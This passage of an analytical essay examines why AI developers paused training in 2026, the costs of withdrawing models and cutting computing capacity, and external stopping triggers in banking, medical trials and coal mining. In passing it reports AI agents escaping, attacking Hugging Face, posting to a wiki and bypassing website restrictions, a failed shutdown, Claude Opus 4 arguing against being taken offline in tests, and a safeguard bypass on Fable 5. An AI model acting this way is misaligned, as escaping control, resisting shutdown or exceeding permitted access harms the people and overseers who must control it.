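The simplest explanation is that the companies were worried. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its environments in April, when few outsiders would have noticed if it hadn't. OpenAI restricted its research clusters right after the July attack. If Radar Digital's count of 11 days is right, the September suspension began on the day of the escape, five days before the announcement. But the count may start when staff stopped that one run, in which case the wider pause could have come later. Mowshowitz (2026) is less willing to assume good motives in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that events may force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

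Lawmakers were pressing both companies. TechSpot noted a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation came one day before the companies signed the White House accord. A company might pause so that Congress sees no need for a law. But President Trump had made the threat of a law less believable by telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. Both companies were also asking for rules. In June, before the attack, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" should determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By August Altman was promising that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Without the incidents, fear of a future law seems too weak to explain that change. Altman's support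 for Amodei's call to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so slowing down carried legal risks too.

Either scarce computing power or worry about safety could explain why OpenAI held back its largest run. If chips were scarce, holding back that run would free the most of them at a time when the company was turning away subscribers. But a shortage doesn't explain OpenAI's other actions well. It added monitoring that uses more chips, rebuilt its test environments, and abandoned a run it had already paid for. There is no comparable evidence that a shortage caused Anthropic's delay, though a company could easily describe a delay caused by late chips as a safety measure, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

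Publicity probably influenced what the companies announced more than what they did. Both were preparing to go public during the summer, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to each other. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched new models at about the time it disclosed its summer pause. Yet the announcements included much that a publicist would have left out, such as the failed shutdown.

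Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day the November delay was announced, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong written before any of these stops, described a pause costing the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. But that was a different kind of pause, in which safety researchers halt training because their evidence no longer shows that the model is safe. A company that stops for that reason is telling investors that its next product may not work, and they might well sell.

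The companies seem most likely to have paused training in the summer because they were worried about specific faults, a worry heightened by public attention. That is only somewhat reassuring, because they knew roughly what had gone wrong and could fix part of it in weeks, as Johnson & Johnson could with its packaging. None of the pauses showed what the companies would do about a danger they didn't know how to fix.

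### Staff warnings and three dismissals

Leaders at both companies heard the bad news about their models. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Pierson had no comparable support at Boeing. Dan Shipper, an executive outside the AI developers, told Axios that researchers had found the problem "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

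The pauses didn't settle these worries. In November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that some insiders thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. Staff also disagreed about whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The summer's incidents support this, since several began during tests of unreleased models. Anonymous employees may not speak for their colleagues, and worried ones have more reason to call a reporter. Still, their accounts suggest that managers heard the warnings but their response didn't convince the staff.

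People outside learned of incidents more slowly. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It did so a day after independent researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on an old German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). TechSpot reported that an agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities there heard about it only in September. OpenAI promised to publish rules for disclosing such behavior.

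On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject that explanation and say the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

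The dismissals fit threat rigidity's prediction that leaders under threat tighten control, but they fit ordinary enforcement of a confidentiality rule equally well. A company whose models have been breaking into computers has good reason to guard the details of its security, whether or not its managers also want less criticism. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

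Whoever is right, cautious employees will say less if they can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired. OpenAI had already restarted training when it announced the dismissals, but it didn't disclose this for another two weeks. During that time, an evaluator who wanted to know whether the pause was still in force would have had to ask an employee.

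## Withdrawing a released model and cutting computing capacity

Customers could still use their models during the training pauses of 2026. But when a developer withdraws a released model, much of the income from it can stop the same day, because customers who pay by the token pay nothing for a model they can't use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the small pieces of data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

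Cutting computing capacity is hard for a different reason. Developers sign contracts for chips and data centers years ahead and may have to keep paying for capacity they no longer want.

### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It brought the model back for paying subscribers only. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted.

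OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went better. The company first gave its newer models more personality and let users choose a friendlier style. On January 29, 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, since people who didn't pay couldn't choose it. On a service with 500 million users, 0.1 percent would be half a million people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users' attempts to make a substitute.

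This time OpenAI kept to its decision, though it gave up less than the announcement might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses could still use GPT-4o through the company's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

A vocal minority can get a commercial withdrawal reversed in a day. OpenAI had little reason to resist, because it could restore the model easily and the people complaining were paying customers. It seems to have been able to retire the model later because it gave notice and offered a better substitute, but a developer that discovered a serious danger might have no time to give notice and no substitute to offer.

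A safety reason would give the company more cause to refuse to bring a model back, and might persuade some users to accept the loss. Others might want the model because of the trait that made it unsafe. People can like a model because it flatters them, even if the flattery harms them, so their complaints would be a poor guide to whether it should return. We can't infer from the GPT-4o episode whether OpenAI would have refused to restore the model in August 2025 if it had thought the model dangerous.

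### What Anthropic keeps when it retires a model

Developers retire old models partly to make room for new ones. The cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company promised in that announcement that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released to the public. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic's staff use heavily, even if the company never sells them.

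Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. It does this partly for safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and sometimes misbehaved when the testers left it no acceptable way to object. The company also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences that matter morally. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more help for users who valued particular models. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

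Keeping the weights should make a withdrawal easier to order, because the company can reverse it. But the weights of a model that Anthropic withdrew as too dangerous would still exist, and somebody could steal them. The announcement makes no exception for such a model. It covers how Anthropic retires models and doesn't specify what danger would make the company withdraw one.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

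In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on security grounds. The company had released them on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations defending computer systems.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

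The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that such a narrow finding didn't justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it also said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little evidence to weigh against its objection.

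Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organizations have Mythos back on June 26 and lifted its controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI also limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did so at the government's request and said such vetting shouldn't become the long-term default.

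Fable's withdrawal shows that a developer can switch off a closed model almost immediately, even if it thinks the order to do so is mistaken. The case was easy in one respect, because the models had been available for three days, too short for many businesses to have rebuilt their work around them. It is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have withdrawn them on its own judgment, since the company didn't think they were dangerous enough to withdraw. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written while the models were still offline, pointed out that outsiders could hardly tell the withdrawal from a pause.

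An order like this may change what developers do before a release. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. That fear could lead a developer to test more thoroughly, or to keep a model for its own staff, where there are no customers to lose.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could repair Fable because it is a closed model. People who download an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer. If the developer later publishes a safer version, anyone with the old file can keep using it. They can also leave out any classifier that came with it, or retrain the model to remove its refusals.

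A car recall works largely because the owners want safer brakes, but people who downloaded a model to attack computer systems have no such reason to cooperate. If 10,000 people had copies and 99 percent deleted them, 100 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could make 10,000 more. A court could order websites to stop offering the file, which would make it harder for new users to find but wouldn't remove private copies that nobody knew about. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer be sure of stopping the model's use.

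### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for

Shortly before listing its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, Anthropic published accounts that allow an estimate of what scaling down would cost. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This left an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented on short contracts.

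Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of the rest runs to 2045. The contracts require Anthropic to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, with some exceptions, whether or not it uses the capacity.

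A year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic therefore can't make these payments from revenue unless its revenue keeps growing, and it has other bills as well.

In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that its future models might soon reach the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which would make them "highly capable" under its safety policy (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). So Anthropic has committed to two decades of payments while expecting that it may soon meet a condition that could require it to wait.

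Anthropic's shareholders have less power over such a decision than shareholders at most companies. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October version of the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. But a month later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals. Its contracts with suppliers are a bigger obstacle than its shareholders to a lasting cut in computing capacity.

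### A six-week delay and a 30 percent cut

Payments that Anthropic must make whatever it decides are like sunk costs, in that they give it no reason by themselves to continue, but they do remove a financial reason to stop. Pausing saves a company the rent on its chips if it rents them by the day, but not if it has a long contract.

The calculation below spreads the next year's payments evenly over 52 weeks and uses an invented figure, one fifth, for the share of capacity the delayed run would have used.

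| | Six-week training delay | Permanent 30 percent cut, first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments due in the period | $8.1 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Share that pays for unneeded capacity | $1.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Amount Anthropic could stop paying | None | At most $4.3 billion |
| Saving lost because payments are fixed | $1.6 billion | At least $16.6 billion |

Anthropic can afford the delay's $1.6 billion cost, which is about 1 percent of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. The time a delay gives competitors is a bigger problem for the company than the money.

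Under the permanent cut, Anthropic would use 30 percent less capacity, but its bill would fall by no more than 6 percent, so each unit it still used would cost at least a third more. The $4.3 billion is the year's payments under agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Some of those conditions depend on whether suppliers can raise money or get permits, so Anthropic may not be able to cancel even that much. If the cut also reduced the capacity for serving customers, revenue would fall too. A 30 percent fall in revenue would cost $20.4 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

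Capacity is easier to cut in later years. Over the whole life of the contracts, $213.8 billion, or 24 percent, carries such rights or conditions. Anthropic also has at least one flexible contract, under which it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of the company's deals. Canceling would save $11.25 billion in the first year. That is more than $4.3 billion, so the filing probably leaves out the months that Anthropic could cancel, and its costs are less rigid than the table suggests. SpaceX, which owns xAI, could also end the agreement at a bad time for Anthropic.

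A developer that wants the option to scale down would do best to negotiate terms like these before signing. Suppliers would presumably charge more for them, as Anthropic has found they do for short-term capacity.

### Moving the chips to other work

During a short delay, most of the chips need not stand idle. Anthropic's short-term capacity reportedly added $5 billion to its costs in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion for every six weeks. Chips worth $1.6 billion that a delayed run had freed could replace some of that capacity, which the company says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. But Anthropic would have to be able to end the rentals in time, and six weeks is too short to get out of an agreement that requires 90 days' notice. If customers were waiting for more capacity, Anthropic could instead earn money from the chips immediately.

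Safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its models, can also use a great deal of computing power. It brings in no direct revenue and doesn't reduce the supplier's bill, but the company gets some use from the capacity it is paying for.

Moving the chips helps less if the cut is permanent. If Anthropic could earn back the full cost of half the capacity it was stuck with, the $16.6 billion loss would fall to $8.3 billion in the first year. After that, the loss would depend on how long customers kept paying for models that were no longer improving. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and customers would expect larger reductions once rivals had better models.

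Moving chips from training to customer requests also makes a contraction easier to reverse without outsiders noticing, because the developer could switch them back without buying or building anything. Canceling a data center would be harder to reverse, which makes it a more convincing sign that the developer meant to stay smaller, but also much more expensive.

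## External triggers in banking, medicine and mining

Banks, medical researchers and mining companies often have reasons to continue work that ought to stop. Governments and research funders have responded by giving outsiders the power to start the contraction, or by making the organization guarantee the cost in advance. Some of these arrangements have worked well, but others took effect too late or were underfunded.

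### How US law closes a failing bank

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and repaid everyone. A bank with $1 billion in assets that owes $950 million has $50 million in capital, or 5 percent of its assets. If borrowers default on more than that, the rest of the loss falls on depositors or on the government fund that insures them. Owners with almost no capital left may gamble, because somebody else will bear most of any further loss. Regulators may prefer to wait, since closing a bank is unpopular and the bank might recover.

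The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how bank regulators used their discretion in 72 cases. Its 1991 report, *Bank Supervision*, concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, but regulators chose which banks to treat that way, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how well those powers work.

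Congress made action compulsory that December in a law on prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by capital. The table shows the 2011 thresholds for the leverage ratio, which is a bank's core capital as a share of its average assets. Banks also had to meet minimums for two ratios that adjust for how risky their assets are, and a bank that missed any of the three minimums was undercapitalized.

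| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 5 percent or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 4 percent | Limits on some kinds of deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4 percent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and can't grow until the regulator accepts it |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3 percent | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares, shrink or drop a risky activity |
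| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity, a stricter measure, of 2 percent of assets or less | The regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Bank regulators set most of these levels, but Congress barred them from setting the last one below 2 percent. Banks report their own figures every quarter, and examiners visit to check them.

Govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* also limits who can grant extra time. Within 90 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take over a critically undercapitalized bank, or a conservator if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator explains in writing why it would work better. This permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. After about nine months, a bank that is still critically undercapitalized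 can stay open only if it is solvent, is following its plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they don't expect the bank to fail.

### What the capital rule did in the financial crisis

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of these, 270 failed and 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered.

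All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the law was meant to prevent such losses in the vast majority of cases. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the thresholds and had a similar median loss of 29.1 percent. When GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, prompt corrective action seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but a difference that small could have been due to chance.

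In theory, a regulator who closes a bank while it still has capital shouldn't lose anything. A loss of more than a quarter of the assets suggests that they were worth far less than the bank's books showed, though selling them during a crisis would also have lowered their price.

Capital is a late signal because a bank's loans can go bad well before the losses reduce its capital. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that failed after reaching the thresholds had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters.

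Regulators usually knew that something was wrong. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put more than 80 percent of them on a watch list within the two years before they failed. For those banks, the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank hit the capital thresholds or failed. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that regulators had implemented the capital rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect. So regulators acted late, when the law left them little choice, and often hesitated over earlier signs that didn't oblige them to act.

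These figures leave out any banks that stayed healthy because of the rule. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. They also said that 90 days' notice gives possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. State regulators, who can come under heavy pressure to leave a bank open, gained a legal basis for closing it. The threat of closure probably does affect how much capital banks hold, though regulators have some interest in praising their own tools.

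GAO pointed out that an earlier, more sensitive trigger would catch more troubled banks but also force healthy ones to make expensive and unnecessary changes. GAO still recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital, and the regulators generally agreed.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in 2023. GAO noted that both had strong capital measures in 2022, and found that supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 without issuing any enforcement actions. The FDIC initially put the cost to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). GAO then asked Congress to consider requiring the noncapital triggers it had recommended to regulators in 2011.

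### Living wills

After the financial crisis, Congress required large banks to plan their own closure. A bank's resolution plan, or living will, explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without damaging the rest of the financial system. The bank writes the plan, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC judge whether it is credible. If both agencies reject the plan and the bank doesn't correct it, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If the faults persist for two more years, the agencies can order the bank to sell parts of its business.

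In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four of them fixed the faults by the end of the year. Wells Fargo didn't, so the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying nonbank businesses. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it submitted a better plan. The penalty, imposed while the bank was healthy, led it to write an acceptable plan for its own contraction.

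The agencies have to agree before they can impose anything. In the same review, only the FDIC judged Goldman Sachs's plan not credible and only the Federal Reserve judged Morgan Stanley's not credible, so neither bank faced a penalty. Even an accepted plan may not work in a real failure, and the authorities may choose not to use it. The Swiss authorities had prepared for years to wind up Credit Suisse if it failed, but they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it when customers fled in March 2023.

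### The bonds that Credit Suisse wrote off

Write-down bonds are meant to cover part of the cost of closing or rescuing a bank. Investors lend to the bank at a high interest rate and accept that the debt will be written off if a trigger set in the contract is met. The trigger is usually a fall below a minimum capital ratio or a broader "viability event". The bonds make investors pay for part of the failure instead of taxpayers, but they don't shrink the bank's business.

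Credit Suisse had bonds of this kind with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 14.1 percent, about twice the highest capital trigger on the bonds. But a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash if its customers all withdraw their money at once. On March 19, 2023, the day of the UBS deal, the Swiss government amended an emergency ordinance to let the financial regulator, FINMA, order the bonds written off, and FINMA did so that day. Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lost anything, received about 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares.

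About 3,000 bondholders appealed. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court held that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements and that the government's support had supplied cash without directly affecting the bank's capital, so the viability event in the contract had not happened. It also found the new part of the emergency ordinance unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back.

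The ruling isn't final. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court has suspended the other bondholders' cases until that court rules. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court has backed the government in related disputes. It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026). *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that in October the court overturned another ruling by the same lower court and found that the government had lawfully cut senior managers' bonuses. The court may also side with FINMA on the bonds, though canceling a debt is different from canceling a bonus.

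If the lower court was right, the contract's trigger did not apply even as the bank was collapsing, and officials, who had good reason to hurry, improvised a new one over a weekend. But an investor who had compared the capital trigger with the bank's published figures would have concluded that the bonds were safe. An outside body that can rewrite a trigger when it needs to may get the result it wants, but other people can't rely on the old rule when they plan.

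### How the hormone trial stopped

Medical researchers who have spent years on a trial may want to finish it even if the treatment proves harmful. They may also stop too soon because of a run of bad results that occurred by chance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers use a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they apply it ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary before the trial begins. The boundary requires stronger evidence than a single test would, especially early on. A data and safety monitoring board, which is a committee of outside experts, compares the results with the boundary, while the researchers treating the patients don't know who is getting the drug.

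The Women's Health Initiative, a large research program funded by the US government, used this method in a trial of hormone pills that many women took after menopause. The trial gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either estrogen with progestin or a placebo. Many doctors expected the hormones to prevent heart disease. The researchers already suspected that the hormones might cause breast cancer, so the plan included a separate boundary for it. The plan also included an overall index of serious illness and death, so that one bad result would not end a trial that was doing more good than harm.

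The monitoring board examined the results every six months. By late 1999 it had noticed slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among the women taking hormones, but none of these results had crossed a boundary. The board let the trial continue and had the researchers tell the participants about the risks in 2000 and again in 2001.

At the tenth review, on May 31, 2002, the breast cancer result was 3.19, past its boundary of 2.32. The board used a statistic that is zero when the two groups do equally well and moves further from zero as the evidence of harm grows. The overall index also indicated harm, so the board recommended stopping the trial, which had been due to run until 2005. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which ran the program, accepted the recommendation, and in July the researchers told the women to stop taking the pills.

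For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, about 38 developed breast cancer, compared with 30 on placebo. There were also seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease and eight more strokes, but five fewer hip fractures. No individual doctor could have noticed differences this small. Wyeth, which made the pills and supplied them for the trial, had a great deal to lose, but it didn't get to decide whether the trial should stop.

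It is debatable whether the board should have acted on the heart results two years earlier. Women kept taking pills that were probably harming some of them, but doctors might not have believed the result if the board had stopped the trial at the first worrying sign. The boundary also didn't rule out stopping sooner. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health ended a companion trial of estrogen alone because of an increased risk of stroke, although the results had not crossed any boundary and the monitoring board was divided.

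The trial stopped in an orderly way partly because the researchers knew what to do next and had money to keep studying the women's health after they stopped taking the pills. The researchers had less control over how others used the result. Hormone prescriptions fell sharply, even among women much younger than the average participant, who was 63. Later analyses suggested that the balance of risks was better for women who started hormones near menopause.

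### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Closing a mine costs money, and by then the mine no longer earns any. A 1977 US law therefore requires a coal company to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before it gets a permit to mine. The regulator, usually a state agency, sets the amount. Most companies put up cash or property, or pay an insurer to guarantee the money, but the law also lets states accept a company's own promise to pay, called a self-bond.

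Only financially strong companies qualify, such as those with a net worth of at least $10 million, debts no more than 2.5 times their net worth, and more than enough cash and other short-term assets to cover their short-term bills. A company that stops qualifying has 90 days to find another guarantee. If it can't, it must stop mining and start restoring the land. On paper, this is a strict external trigger for contraction, with a deadline as short as the one for failing banks.

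Wyoming had to apply the rule in May 2015, when it decided that Alpha Natural Resources no longer qualified. Alpha had guaranteed $411 million of restoration work in the state with only its own promise to pay. It filed for bankruptcy in August, before the 90 days were up. Wyoming then let Alpha keep mining during the bankruptcy in return for a priority claim on $61 million, about 15 percent of the total. Arch Coal went bankrupt the following January and reached a similar deal, which covered $75 million of its $486 million in promises. Peabody Energy, another large coal company with self-bonds, filed for bankruptcy in April.

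Wyoming had reasons beyond weakness not to close the mines. Closing them would have cut off the income that might pay for restoring them and put many people out of work. But those consequences were predictable when the state first accepted the self-bonds, because the state needs a company's promised closure money when the company is no longer prosperous and may struggle to pay.

Taxpayers avoided most of the cost because the three companies or the buyers of their mines later replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees. In 2018 federal auditors suggested that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal mines. An outside guarantee can still be far too small, because regulators set the amount before anyone knows what will go wrong. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, leaving cyanide and metals draining toward a river, the state held a bond of less than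 $10 million for a cleanup that has cost more than $150 million.

### When an external trigger works

| Trigger | Is the signal early? | Who measures? | How much discretion is there? | Is there a plan and money for what follows? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank capital rule | No | The bank, with checks by examiners | Little once the bank reaches the lowest category, a lot before | Yes, a receiver and an insurance fund |
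| Living wills | Yes, regulators review them while the bank is healthy | Two regulators, from the bank's own plan | A lot | A plan, which regulators may not use |
| Credit Suisse's bonds | No | The bank and its regulator | Little in the capital trigger, a lot under emergency law | Yes, the canceled debt |
| Hormone trial | Fairly | An independent board | Some | Yes, continued medical follow-up |
| Coal self-bonds | No | The state, from the company's accounts | Little in law, a lot in practice | No |

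The hormone trial comes closest to meeting all the conditions, and it worked best. The failures show what can happen without these conditions, but a handful of well-known cases can't prove that every condition is necessary.

An early signal matters most where damage spreads quickly. Regulators could not have used the capital rule to save Silicon Valley Bank, because its capital still looked sound. The signal must also be something people can count, such as bad loans or breast cancer cases, although someone still has to decide what number should trigger action.

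An independent measurer helps only if the figures are also independent of the organization being measured. Bank examiners start from the bank's own reports, and a state that checks a coal company's finances reads accounts the company prepared. The hormone trial's board, by contrast, had a comparison group, which made it much harder for anyone to explain away the extra cancers.

Limits on discretion are most useful when they make continuing harder than stopping. Officials could end the estrogen trial before it reached a boundary, and bank regulators can act before capital runs low. But regulators need written reasons and a second agency's agreement to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open. Such limits also help protect the person who has to order a stop from the kind of pressure OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

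Even a strict rule can become impossible to enforce without money and a plan for what comes next. Wyoming had a clear threshold, a 90-day deadline and the legal power to stop the mining, but it settled for 15 cents on the dollar because nobody had set aside the money to restore the land.

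## External triggers for AI developers, compared with conditional commitments

The European Commission can make a developer take an AI model off the European market, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Both powers apply to models already on sale. No European Union, California or New York law automatically stops a training run when a model crosses a danger threshold, though several people, including Anthropic's chief executive, have proposed such a rule.

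### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers escalate. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can test the model, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

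An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The current text in the European Commission's *Article 93* shows that the amendment did not change the power to withdraw a model. The article uses the word "requests", but a developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

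Three percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. The maximum fine would be lower because it is based on the previous year's sales, which were much smaller. A developer might accept such a fine to keep selling a model that earned more. Having to withdraw the model is a stronger threat because the developer would lose that income.

The summer's incidents gave the Commission its first chance to use these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 6, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might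 open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act may also not cover the incidents under investigation, because it exempts research and the incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. Stanciuc's report cites people familiar with the matter who think the companies may still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, the Commission could withdraw a finished model but could not have ordered the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make.

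### What California and New York left out

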